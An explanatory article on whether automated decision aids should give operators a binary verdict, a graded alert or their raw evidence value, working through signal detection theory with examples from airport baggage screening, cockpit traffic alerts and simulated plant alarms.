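# Should an automated aid give its operator a verdict, a graded alert or its raw evidence?

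## What can an automated aid tell the person it assists?

An automated decision aid assesses a case and reports to a person, who makes the final decision. Such aids warn pilots about converging aircraft, mark suspicious spots on mammograms and pick out faulty goods on a production line. At airports, software searches X-ray images of cabin baggage for explosives and draws a red frame around any area that might contain them. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) write in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* that an airport can either send a flagged bag straight to a second search or leave the screener to judge from the image whether the alarm is true. The form of the software's report starts to matter when the screener makes that judgment.

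Suppose the software gives each image a single score, which is higher the more closely the bag's contents resemble an explosive. One bag scores 1.3. The software raises an alarm for any score above 0.84, so the screen could show "threat". If the designers have added a second cut-off at 1.64 and keep the word "threat" for scores above that, the screen could show "probable threat". It could also show the score itself, 1.3.

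The score is the aid's *evidence value*, a continuous number for how strongly a case points towards or away from a threat. A plain "threat" is a *binary report*, which has two categories, alarm and no alarm. "Probable threat" belongs to a *graded report*, which has three or more ordered categories. Both kinds of report are *discretised*, meaning they sort the evidence value into a fixed set of categories. Showing the operator the 1.3 itself, as a numeral, a bar or a dial, is *direct evidence sharing*.

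| Type of report | Bag scoring 0.2 | Bag scoring 1.3 | Bag scoring 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary report | no alarm | threat | threat |
| Graded report | clear | probable threat | threat |
| Direct evidence sharing | 0.2 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

Graded reports have been tested with student pilots. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, gave them a traffic display whose border turned red for a predicted conflict and amber for a borderline case, where the other aircraft would pass at three or four miles. The display gave no alert for aircraft that would stay farther away.

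### Evidence and criterion

Psychologists analyse this kind of judgement with signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in a 1966 book. The theory calls what the person is looking for the *signal* and everything else *noise*. A laboratory task in Douer and Meyer's *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) illustrates this. Participants acted as quality inspectors and saw one rectangle at a time. Defective items were generally taller than intact ones, but the two ranges of height overlapped, so a rectangle of middling height could have been either. Baggage screening involves the same difficulty. Explosive material without wires or a detonator often looks like a harmless organic mass, as David Huegli notes in *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Zurich centre for security research. Some harmless bags will therefore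 score high and some explosives will score low.

Anyone who has to answer yes or no from such evidence needs a cut-off, which the theory calls the *criterion*. A signal above the criterion is a *hit*, and one below it is a *miss*. Noise above the criterion is a *false alarm*, and noise below it is a *correct rejection*. The hit rate is the share of signals that fall above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of noise cases that do.

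*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how far apart the two populations lie, in standard deviations. The usual version of the theory assumes two bell curves of equal width, and then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. CASRA simulated a scanner like those now at checkpoints, with a hit rate of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If a fifth of harmless bags score above the criterion, the criterion must sit 0.84 standard deviations above the average harmless bag. If 86% of explosives score above it, it must sit 1.08 standard deviations below the average explosive. Adding the two distances gives a d′ of about 1.9. The scores in the running example use this scale, with the average harmless bag at 0 and the average explosive at 1.9.

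Raising the criterion from 0.84 to 1.64 lowers the false-alarm rate to 5% and the hit rate to 60%. These are the figures for another scanner in the CASRA study, and its d′ is again about 1.9. The software is just as good at telling explosives from shampoo as before, but it detects 26 fewer of every hundred explosives and raises 15 fewer false alarms for every hundred harmless bags. A third simulated scanner, which examined only a quarter of the bags, was less sensitive. Its false-alarm rate was also 5%, but its hit rate was 21%, which gives a d′ of about 0.8.

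A separate measure, c, describes how far the criterion is from the midpoint between the two populations. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) gives the formula as c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. Positive values are conservative, meaning that the aid needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm. The value of c is about −0.1 for the 86% scanner and about 0.7 for the 60% scanner.

Where should the criterion go? The standard answer, which Douer and Meyer use, depends on how common signals are and on what each error costs. At the best cut-off, the evidence should be β times as likely to come from a signal as from noise, where

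β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

and p is the share of cases that are signals. (Each cost is the difference in value between the right answer and the wrong one.) In the rectangle task 40% of items were defective. A false alarm left the participant two points worse off than a correct answer, and a miss three points worse off. So β was 1.5 × ⅔, or 1, which puts the cut-off exactly where the two curves cross. Rare signals push the criterion up, and expensive misses push it down. If one bag in a hundred held an explosive and the software decided alone, a criterion of 0.84 would be right only if a miss cost roughly 120 times as much as a false alarm. For a bomb on an aircraft that is hardly extravagant, and Wickens and Colcombe report that designers typically do set thresholds low, because they take misses to be the worse error.

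### Why most alarms for rare events are false

An operator who sees an alarm wants to know whether it is true. The relevant figure is the *positive predictive value*, the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and false alarms. It depends on the quality of the aid and on the base rate, which is how common signals are.

*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) simulated a scanner with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, and 4.2% of the images contained explosives. At those rates, 420 of 10,000 bags would contain explosives, and 315 of them would set off the alarm. About 862 of the 9,580 bags without explosives would also set it off. Of the 1,177 alarms, 27% would be true, but the scanner would be right about 90% of all bags and 99% of those it didn't flag.

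Alarms would be less reliable at real checkpoints, where explosives are rarer. CASRA puts the share of images with explosives at 1–2%, and nearly all of those explosives are simulated ones that the airport inserts to test its staff. At 1%, 100 of every 10,000 bags would contain explosives. The scanner that detects 86% of explosives would raise 86 true alarms and 1,980 false ones, so one alarm in 24 would be true. About one in nine of the stricter scanner's alarms would be true, but it would leave 40 explosives unmarked, compared with 14 for the other scanner.

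The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) worked through it for cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, where even a sensitive warning will mostly sound when no collision is coming. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) demonstrated the effect most directly in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. They kept an alarm system's hit rate at 80% and its false-alarm rate at 40%, and changed only how often faults occurred. Its positive predictive value rose from 0.1 when about one case in twenty was faulty to 0.9 when about four in five were.

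### How people respond to alarms

Manzey and colleagues suspect that operators learn the predictive value of their alarms from experience, but learn little about the aid's hit rate or false-alarm rate. If so, a good aid will seem poor to its operator when the events it detects are rare.

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that trust in a warning system consists of compliance and reliance, and he developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). *Compliance* is acting on an alarm, and *reliance* is carrying on as normal while the alarm is silent. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger measure compliance as the share of alarmed bags that the screener calls a threat, whether the alarm is true or false, and reliance as the share of unalarmed bags that the screener clears. One would expect false alarms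 to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. Several experiments support this, though Manzey and colleagues list others in which false alarms reduced both.

The *cry-wolf effect* is the loss of compliance that follows many false alarms. Manzey and colleagues found it in 56 students who ran a simulated chemical plant and could not check whether an alarm was true. When nine alarms in ten were false, the students ended up answering about 16% of them. When seven or nine in ten were true, they answered nearly all. This behavior is partly sensible. If 90% of alarms are false, the operator has no other way to tell which are true, and answering a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one, ignoring every alarm is right 90% of the time and frees attention for other work.

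Professional screeners can also check the X-ray image. In the CASRA study they complied with 48% of alarms when half the alarms were true, and with 28% and 32% in the two conditions where three in ten were true. With the 86% scanner they dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. They still complied more often with true alarms than with false ones and cleared most of the false ones, which is the reason for having a screener. It is a little worrying that the study's alarms were much more likely to be true than those at a checkpoint, since its predictive values imply explosives in roughly one bag in twelve.

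The same people can show low compliance and high reliance. When Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger hid bombs in electronic devices and left the devices inside packed bags, screeners ignored many alarms and also missed most of the bombs that the software did not mark.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the neglect or underuse of automation *disuse*, and overreliance on it *misuse*. They attribute disuse largely to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who set the threshold without considering the base rate. Some alarms deserve to be ignored, so ignoring one is disuse only when a person gives the aid's report less weight than its accuracy warrants. Douer and Meyer measured a clear case. Their participants saw heavily overlapping rectangles, which limited them to a d′ of 1, and worked with an aid whose d′ was 2.3. Together they reached 2.0, so the participants would have done better to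 ignore the rectangles and copy the aid.

### Accuracy, confidence and evidence

Saying that an aid should "show how sure it is" doesn't specify which number it should show. An aid's average accuracy, its confidence in a case and its evidence value in that case can differ greatly.

Average accuracy is the share of all cases that the aid gets right. It describes the aid's overall record, so it is the same for every bag, and for rare events it can be a poor guide even to the aid's quality. At a base rate of 1%, the scanner with a 60% hit rate classifies about 95% of bags correctly and the one with an 86% hit rate about 80%, while software that never raised an alarm would classify 99% correctly.

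Confidence is the probability that the aid's answer is correct this time. The evidence value is where this case falls on the aid's scale. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) had people judge whether speckled images were mostly orange or mostly blue, with help from an aid that was correct 93% of the time. A typical message from the aid was "Orange 2.14", where the number measured the strength of the evidence for orange. If the two colours are equally common, a value of 2.14 corresponds to a confidence of 99.8% under signal detection theory. A value of 0.2 corresponds to about 65%, even though the aid's overall accuracy is still 93%.

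Turning evidence into confidence requires a base rate. The bag that scored 1.3 has a score about twice as likely to come from an explosive as from a harmless bag. That score means a 66% chance of an explosive in a laboratory where half the bags hold one, but only a 2% chance at a checkpoint where one in a hundred does. A bag that scores 3.0 at the same checkpoint has a 33% chance of holding an explosive, yet a binary aid reports both bags as "threat".

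An aid can also be accurate on average but give confidence ratings that don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) treats accuracy and informative confidence as separate properties that a designer may have to trade off. Its model predicts that a less accurate aid can sometimes help people more if its confidence better indicates when it is wrong, and an experiment with perceptual judgements found such cases.

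### An option that nobody had tried

Designers tested finer reports long before 2017. Bartlett and McCarley cite a 1988 study by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, whose alarms had four levels, and a 2002 study by St. John and Manes, whose search aid ranked possible target locations on five. Some experiments found that people did better with graded reports than with binary ones, and others found no difference. Bartlett and McCarley noticed that all of these aids still measured the strength of the evidence and then sorted it into a few levels before anyone saw it.

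An aid could give the person its measurement without sorting it into categories. In theory this should allow better joint decisions, because no information is lost. Bartlett and McCarley wrote that "this possibility apparently has not been tested empirically", and they began to test it in experiments with messages like "Orange 2.14". To benefit, the person has to be able to use the number. A screener who reads 1.3 has to know what counts as high on that scale, remember how rare explosives are and weigh the figure against their own impression of the image, perhaps within seconds, whereas "threat" needs very little interpretation. Whether people decide better when an aid gives them its verdict, a graded alert or the evidence value itself is therefore an open question for experiments to answer.

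## How much information is lost when evidence becomes a category?

An operator can work out an aid's verdict from its evidence value but cannot recover the value from the verdict. For example, the checkpoint scanner with the 86% hit rate might score one bag 0.9 and another 3.0. A score of 3.0 is about 49 times as likely to come from an explosive as from a harmless bag, while a score of 0.9 is slightly more likely to come from a harmless bag. Both scores are above the alarm threshold of 0.84, so the screener sees the word "threat" for both bags.

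The figure of 49 is a *likelihood ratio*, and a verdict has one too. The scanner's false-alarm rate is 20%, so "threat" has a likelihood ratio of 86/20, or 4.3. That is much too strong for the first bag and much too weak for the second. Whether this matters depends on how the screener reads the image. A screener who has already spotted a detonator will stop both bags anyway. One who is fairly sure the suspicious mass is cheese ought to clear the first bag and stop the second, but can't tell them apart from the word "threat" alone.

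For an ideal user, the value is never worse than the verdict. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) formalizes this idea with the *Blackwell order*, which ranks one signal above another if it is more useful for every decision problem. The ranking doesn't measure how much better the value is, which requires a model of how the person combines the aid's report with their own impression.

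### Combining two evidence values

Suppose the person's impression of a case is also a number with bell-shaped errors. If zero is midway between the signal and noise averages on each scale, and each population has a standard deviation of 1, then signals average +d′/2 and noise averages −d′/2. The height of each bell curve at x is proportional to exp[−(x − average)²/2]. Dividing the signal curve by the noise curve gives exp(d′x), so the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′x.

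If the person and the aid err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply and the logarithms add:

log likelihood ratio = d′person × xperson + d′aid × xaid

When signals and noise are equally common, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best possible rule is to answer "signal" whenever this sum is above zero. This is *optimal weighting*, in which each source counts in proportion to its sensitivity.

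To see how good the rule is, take a person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3. When a signal is present their evidence values average 1 and 1.5, so the weighted sum averages 2 × 1 + 3 × 1.5 = 6.5. For noise it averages −6.5, which puts the two averages 13 apart. Each source contributes its variance of 1 times the square of its weight, so the variance of the sum is 2² + 3², which is also 13. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives 13/√13 = √13, or 3.61. The same steps with letters in place of numbers give

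joint d′ = √(d′person² + d′aid²)

Pollack and Madans gave the formula for combinations of detectors in 1964. Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, worked out how a group's best achievable performance depends on its size, each member's sensitivity and the correlation between members' observations. Bartlett and McCarley treat a person and an aid as a group of two. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, derives the same mathematics for one person combining information from two senses.

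A person who doesn't know which source is better might just add the two values up. The averages are then d′person + d′aid apart and the standard deviation is √2, so

joint d′ = (d′person + d′aid) / √2

This is *equal weighting*. It gives 3.54 in the example, barely less than the optimum, and it matches the optimum when both sources are equally good. It fails when the sources differ greatly, and if the person's d′ is less than about 0.41 times the aid's, the person would do better to copy the aid.

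### The best use of a verdict

A binary aid leaves the person with their own evidence value and a yes or a no. Robinson and Sorkin (1985) modelled how a person might use these in *A contingent criterion model of computer assisted detection*. The aid answers first, and the person then judges the case with a *contingent criterion*, which is lower after a "yes" and higher after a "no". If the two errors cost the same, the best criterion is the point where the person's own evidence has a likelihood ratio of

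β = [1 − p(signal | report)] / p(signal | report)

Here p(signal | report) is the probability of a signal given the aid's report. After an alarm, this probability is the positive predictive value. The rule also works for graded reports, which need one criterion for each category.

At a checkpoint where one bag in a hundred holds an explosive, and a missed bomb and a needless search are treated as equally bad, β is 99 before the scanner gives a result. An alarm from the 86% scanner lowers β to 23, and no alarm raises it to about 566. So even after an alarm, a screener who followed the rule would want strong evidence from the image. If a missed bomb is treated as worse than a needless search, all three values are divided by the same factor.

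Because the log likelihood ratio is d′ × x, a given β corresponds to a criterion at c = ln β / d′person on the person's scale. The joint hit rate then mixes two situations, signals that the aid detected and signals that it missed. The joint false-alarm rate mixes noise that the aid wrongly flagged with noise that it passed. An online supplement from the American Psychological Association, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, sets out the formulas:

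hit rate = HRaid × Φ(d′person/2 − cyes) + (1 − HRaid) × Φ(d′person/2 − cno)

false-alarm rate = FARaid × Φ(−d′person/2 − cyes) + (1 − FARaid) × Φ(−d′person/2 − cno)

HRaid and FARaid are the aid's own hit and false-alarm rates. Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the standard bell curve into the proportion below it. The joint d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The result is the ceiling for a binary report, but it has no formula as neat as the one for optimal weighting. Meyer and Kuchar (2021), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, therefore computed it for many pairs of sensitivities, adjusting the aid's own threshold each time until the joint d′ was as high as possible. They then looked for a simple expression that came close:

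joint d′ ≈ √(d′person² + d′aid² − 0.3 × d′person × d′aid)

The last term is roughly the loss from rounding to two categories. For a person and an aid who both have a d′ of 1, the highest joint d′ is about 1.3, compared with 1.41 for optimal weighting. If the aid's d′ is 2 and the person's is still 1, the highest joint d′ is 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. The approximation fails when one source has less than 0.3 times the sensitivity of the other. It then gives a joint d′ below that of the better source, although an ideal user could match the better source by ignoring the worse one.

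### A worked example

In the earlier example, the person has a d′ of 2 and the aid has a d′ of 3. Signals occur in half of all cases, and both kinds of error are equally bad. The person's evidence averages 1 for signals, and 84.1% of a bell curve centred on 1 lies above zero, so the person alone is right 84.1% of the time. The aid's evidence averages 1.5 for signals, so the aid alone is right 93.3% of the time.

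If the aid reports only "yes" or "no", a "yes" is true 93.3% of the time, so β = 0.067/0.933 = 0.072. Dividing the natural logarithm of β, −2.64, by the person's d′ of 2 gives a criterion of −1.32. After a "no", the criterion is +1.32. The average noise case gives the person a value of −1, which is above −1.32, so the person should agree with a "yes" even when the case looks like average noise, and disagree only when the value is below −1.32.

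When a signal is present, the aid detects it 93.3% of the time, and the person then agrees 99.0% of the time. The aid misses the other 6.7%, and the person rescues 37.5% of those. Altogether they detect 0.933 × 0.990 + 0.067 × 0.375 = 94.9% of signals. By symmetry they are right about 94.9% of noise cases too, and the joint d′ is 3.27. (The approximation gives 3.35, a little too high.)

A four-category report splits each verdict into a clear and a weak version, with cuts at −1, 0 and 1 on the aid's scale:

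| Aid's report | Share of signals | Share of noise | Likelihood ratio | Person's best criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear yes | 69.1% | 0.6% | 111 | −2.36 |
| Weak yes | 24.2% | 6.1% | 4.0 | −0.69 |
| Weak no | 6.1% | 24.2% | 0.25 | +0.69 |
| Clear no | 0.6% | 69.1% | 0.009 | +2.36 |

A plain "yes" covers both of the top rows and has a likelihood ratio of 14. With four categories, the person overrules a weak "yes" fairly readily but almost never overrules a clear one. The same calculation as before, with four terms instead of two, gives 96.0% correct and a joint d′ of 3.50. With the full evidence value and optimal weighting, the person and the aid together reach 96.4% correct.

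| What the person has to go on | Correct | Errors per 1,000 cases | Joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own evidence only | 84.1% | 159 | 2.00 |
| Aid's verdict only | 93.3% | 67 | 3.00 |
| Own evidence and binary report | 94.9% | 51 | 3.27 |
| Own evidence and three categories | 95.8% | 42 | 3.46 |
| Own evidence and four categories | 96.0% | 40 | 3.50 |
| Own evidence and aid's value, equal weights | 96.1% | 39 | 3.54 |
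| Own evidence and aid's value, optimal weights | 96.4% | 36 | 3.61 |

Splitting each verdict in two recovers about 70% of the accuracy lost in the binary report if the cuts are at ±1, and about 80% if they are at ±0.7. The three-category report in the table recovers about 60%. It has a single "unsure" band from −0.5 to 0.5, which covers about 14% of cases and leaves them entirely to the person.

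The pattern barely changes when the person and the aid both have a d′ of 2. Each alone is right 84.1% of the time. Together they are right 90.3% of the time with a binary report, 91.7% with the four categories and 92.1% with the full value, for joint d′ values of 2.60, 2.76 and 2.83. Working together helps much more here, as expected when both are equally accurate, and rounding reduces performance slightly more.

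Engineers have studied the same problem in chains of sensors, where each sensor passes a short message to the next and the last one decides. *Bayesian Design of Tandem Networks for Distributed Detection With Multi-bit Sensor Decisions* (Tarighati and Jaldén, 2014) uses a formula by Peter Swaszek as a benchmark. For a chain of two sensors with a yes-or-no message, the formula gives the same 90.3%. In the paper's simulations of longer chains, four possible messages were considerably better than two, and sixteen came very close to unrounded values. The paper's algorithm also chose where to put the cuts, which designers of warning displays have to do themselves.

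The last step in the worked example, from four categories to the full value, raises d′ by only 0.1, which an experiment would struggle to detect. Jones finds that quite different ways of combining evidence often predict similar sensitivities, and estimates that it can take at least 400 trials to distinguish a person who uses one source from a person who makes a separate decision about each of two. A small study that finds no difference between a graded report and an evidence value would therefore be weak evidence that people can't use the value, because people who use both perfectly could easily produce the same result.

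### Where the extra errors come from

In the main example, the person's lean and the aid's verdict agree in 796 of every 1,000 cases. They are both right in 785 of these and both wrong in 11. A more detailed report would change none of those answers, because two pieces of evidence that favor the same answer still favor it however they are weighted.

In the other 204 cases the aid and the person disagree. The aid is right in 148 of them and the person in 56, so always copying the aid would produce 56 errors. Used as well as possible, a binary report reduces that to 41, a four-category report to 29 and the full value to 25. Replacing the binary report with the full value therefore raises accuracy from 80% to 88% in the disputed cases, but only from 94.9% to 96.4% overall.

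Suppose the person's evidence is −1, typical of noise, and the aid's is positive. If the aid's value is only 0.2, the weighted sum is 2 × (−1) + 3 × 0.2 = −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% chance of a signal. If the aid's value is 2.5, the sum is 5.5 and the chance is above 99%. A person who sees only the aid's "yes" can't distinguish the two cases. They should estimate the chance at 65% and follow the aid in both, which will be a mistake four times out of five in cases like the first.

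If signals are rare, detail also matters when the person and the aid lean the same way. Suppose a screener's look at an image has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of an explosive, at a checkpoint where one bag in a hundred holds one. An alarm from the aid would raise the probability to 30%. A score of 1.3 would raise it to only 16%, and a score of 3.0 to 83%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much agreement can add when a disease is rare. One patient in a thousand is ill, and a doctor and an AI system each catch 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. A flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease. If they err independently, flags from both mean an 83.1% chance.

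### The wrong weights

All these upper limits assume a person who knows both scales, gives each source its proper weight and combines them without error. People fall well short of that, most often by giving a good aid too little weight.

A binary report leaves little margin for this mistake. Suppose the person in the main example moves their criterion in the right direction but only half as far as they should, to ±0.66. The pair are then right 93.0% of the time, slightly worse than the aid alone. Meyer and Kuchar found more generally that too little trust in a very good aid makes the pair less accurate than the aid alone, and too much trust in a poor one makes them less accurate than the person alone. The more the person and the aid differ in sensitivity, the narrower the range of trust that helps.

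Halving the weight on the aid's full evidence value does less damage. The joint d′ falls from 3.61 to 3.40, and the pair are still right 95.5% of the time, better than with a perfectly used binary report. This is because a very strong value remains strong when halved, whereas half the weight of a "yes" is often too little to change the person's mind. In theory, the weights don't need to be precise. The best ratio of the person's weight to the aid's is 0.67, but any ratio between about 0.15 and 1.65 beats the ceiling for the binary report.

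But this argument assumes that the person reads the number on the right scale. Someone who doesn't know the scale may fall outside that range. Reading a value, remembering it and combining it with a visual impression may also add random error. If that error has a standard deviation of about 0.56 on the aid's scale, the joint d′ with optimal weighting drops to 3.27, which eliminates the theoretical advantage over a perfectly used verdict. People don't have to read a value to use a verdict, although they can also apply their own criterion inconsistently.

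The theory also assumes that the person's own d′ is fixed, but an alert may change it. In 1995 work discussed by Meyer and Kuchar, Papastavrou and Lehto found signs that people discriminate differently when an alert is present, perhaps because it makes them look more carefully. If so, even a crude verdict could help more than these calculations predict.

### Shared errors

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A screener and a scanner's software examine the same bag, and a block of organic material that resembles an explosive may fool them both. If ρ is the correlation between their errors for a given kind of case, the best possible joint sensitivity is

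joint d′ = √[(d′person² + d′aid² − 2ρ × d′person × d′aid) / (1 − ρ²)]

When ρ is zero, this is the earlier formula. If the person has a d′ of 2 and the aid has a d′ of 3, a ρ of 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 3.61 to 3.06, so even an ideal user of the full evidence value barely improves on the aid. At a ρ of two-thirds, the person's evidence adds nothing. Two equally good judges keep more of the benefit of combining their evidence. If each has a d′ of 2, a ρ of 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 2.83 to 2.31. A negative correlation would raise the ceiling, since the errors would tend to cancel.

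Negative correlations between human and model errors seem hard to obtain. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) compared people's prediction errors with those of language models and found positive correlations, strong on a set of forecasting questions and more modest on the TESS collection of studies. The researchers then tried prompts that told the models to correct likely human errors, to argue against the human's view or to attend to different information. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation.

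The correlation leaves people less to gain from combining the two sources, and those who ignore it lose more by using the wrong weights. If the person in the example weights each source as if the evidence were independent, a ρ of 0.5 brings the joint d′ to 2.98, just below the aid's own 3. If the person instead has a d′ of 3 and the aid a d′ of 2, the joint d′ is still 2.98, so using the aid makes the person's decisions slightly worse even though it provides real information.

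### When more information hurts

An ideal user can always ignore what isn't useful, and so never loses by receiving more. Amin and colleagues separate this principle from what happens to everyone else. In their model the benefit of an aid is

benefit = value of the new information − cost of using it wrongly

The equation holds exactly for certain standard measures of loss, such as squared error. The second term is zero for an ideal user, but for other people it can exceed the first, and then the aid does harm. A finer report offers more information, but people may also misuse it more badly, so both terms can rise together. Whether the finer report helps a particular person therefore depends on how the second term changes.

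*Correlation neglect* is the mistake of treating a second opinion as independent when it rests partly on the same evidence. Suppose a person averages ten equally good readings of some quantity, and an aid averages four readings, three of which the person already has. If the person combines the two averages, weighting each by its number of readings, those three readings count twice. If the average squared error of a single reading is 1, the person's error rises from 0.100 to 0.102. A person who noticed the overlap would add only the one new reading, and the error would fall to 0.091.

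In the model, double counting leaves a person worse off only if they already knew more than half of the aid's evidence. With a moderate overlap, a capable enough aid adds enough new information to help anyway. With a very large overlap, the aid never helps the person, and it is better to let the person decide alone or, once the aid is good enough, to let the aid decide.

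## Do graded alarms help operators who are busy with another task?

The calculations above assume a person who gives each case their full attention. Pilots and control-room operators usually have other work to do. When an alarm interrupts them, they must decide, before looking at any evidence themselves, whether to leave that work. If most alarms are false, they lose time by checking every one, and risk missing something serious by ignoring them.

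*Likelihood alarms* are graded alerts meant for operators who are busy with another task. Designers set two or more thresholds on the aid's evidence scale, so each level of alert has its own positive predictive value. For example, one in 24 of the checkpoint scanner's alarms is true. Adding a second threshold at 1.64 would split those alarms into two groups. About one in nine would be true above the new threshold, but only one in 58 below it. The scanner would still mark the same bags, but a busy screener would know which alerts to look at first.

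Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alarms for busy operators in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). They expected operators to leave a minor alert until they had a free moment, and to respond to a serious one at once. Colcombe (2006) describes their experiment in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*. Participants did an easy or hard tracking task while diagnosing signals with the help of an automatic monitor. The monitor gave either a binary alarm or one of four levels, from no signal through "possible signal" and "likely signal" to "urgent signal", in colours or in speech. The type of alarm made no difference to tracking, and the four levels improved diagnosis only when tracking was hard. Only four people took part, so the experiment was little more than a pilot study.

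### Sorting alarms that are mostly false

Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, tested 30 students. The students did a tracking task and managed the fuel in a set of tanks on one screen. A second screen, at a right angle to the first, raised alarms about two engines. To check an alarm, a student had to turn away from the main tasks and press a key that displayed the oil temperature and pressure. The student then either reset the system or cancelled.

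Every student spent half an hour with a binary alarm and half an hour with a graded one. Each version sounded 100 times, and 18 of those alarms were true. The binary version always showed a yellow circle and the word "WARNING". The graded version showed the yellow circle for 84 alarms, of which 5% were true, and a red circle and the word "DANGER" for the other 16, of which 88% were true. The experimenters told the students how reliable each kind of alarm was.

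With the binary alarm, the students investigated 56% of the true alarms and 54% of the false ones, which they could not tell apart before looking. With the graded alarm, they investigated 80% of the true alarms and 27% of the false ones, roughly what would happen if they investigated nearly every red alarm and a quarter of the yellow ones. The improvement on true alarms was larger in the busiest parts of the session, when the students had to track by hand and deal with failing fuel pumps.

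Under the scoring rules, students could earn more points with the graded alarm while interrupting their main tasks less often. If a student always dealt with the engine correctly after looking, then looking into a true alarm earned three points and ignoring it lost three. Looking into a false alarm earned nothing on balance, and ignoring it earned one point. On points alone, it was therefore worth looking into any alarm that had more than a one-in-seven chance of being true. Binary alarms had an 18% chance of being true, so the best policy was to look into all 100, for 54 points. With the graded alarm, the best policy was to look into the 16 red alarms and ignore the rest, for 110 points and 84 fewer interruptions.

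Bustamante's (2005) master's thesis, *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload*, appears to describe the same 30 students and reports that they also handled the engine faults better with the graded alarm. The red alarms also had a more alarming word and a higher pitch, so the students may have responded partly to how urgent the alarms seemed. However, Bustamante and Bliss cite earlier work in which an alarm's predictive value mattered much more than its apparent urgency.

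Grading should help much less when nearly all alarms are true, because there are few false alarms to screen out. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, tested this with 40 students in a similar flight task. They set the alarm's reliability at 10% or 90% by changing how often engines failed. At 10%, accuracy was 0.77 with graded alarms and 0.51 with binary ones. At 90%, it was 0.50 with both, because the students in those groups responded to practically every alarm, and anyone who does that scores 0.50 on the study's accuracy measure. The score therefore doesn't indicate poor performance.

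### When operators can check an alarm

A screener can check an alarm against the X-ray image and a pilot can check one against the traffic, but with many remote alarms the operator has only the alarm. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared the two situations. Their 60 participants ran a simulated chemical plant like the one in Manzey and colleagues' cry-wolf experiments. The main task was to work out how much of each chemical the plant lacked and order that amount. Every eight seconds an automatic system also tested a container of the finished product, and participants could click "repair" if they thought it was faulty. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 for repairing a good container or passing a faulty one.

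Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty. The binary system showed a red light for 68 containers, of which 43% were faulty, and missed one faulty container. The graded system used the same first threshold, so it flagged the same 68 containers, but it showed red for 16 and amber for the other 52, with a message that the molecular weight was "possibly too high". Half of the participants in each condition could click to see a picture of the container's contents before deciding. A good container had 15 green marks and a faulty one had 16, so a correct count showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

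| | Binary alarm | Graded system: warning | Graded system: alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that were true | 43% | 29% | 88% |
| Repaired, when checking was impossible | about 70% | 31% | 99% |
| Repaired at once, when checking was possible | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| Checked first, when checking was possible | 92% | 92% | 37% |

Without the picture, people made fewer wrong decisions with the graded system. With the picture, they made far fewer with either system, and the difference between the systems disappeared, probably because a person who checks nearly every alert doesn't need to know how likely it is to be true.

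The graded system still saved time. The rates in the table imply about 63 checks per 100 containers with the binary alarm and 54 with the graded one, because participants trusted most of the red alarms enough to repair the container immediately. They also completed more orders with the graded system, whether or not they could check. Wiczorek and Manzey say in their abstract that checking reduced the number of orders only in the binary group, but their test found no reliable difference between the groups in the size of that reduction.

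Participants also said they trusted the graded system more, although it made its mistakes on the same containers. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people don't count a false warning as an error, because "possibly too high" isn't wrong if the weight turns out to be normal.

Checking was unusually easy in this plant, since one click removed all doubt. Wiczorek and Manzey contrast this with a 2008 experiment by Bustamante, in which the extra information still left at least a 12% chance of error. In that experiment, the extra information helped people with a binary alarm but not those with a graded alarm, perhaps because the graded alarm had already given them nearly as much information.

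### Probability matching

Of the warnings, 29% were true, and participants who couldn't check them repaired 31% of the containers that set one off. This is *probability matching*, in which people respond to an alert about as often as it is correct. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described it in responses to alarms in 1995.

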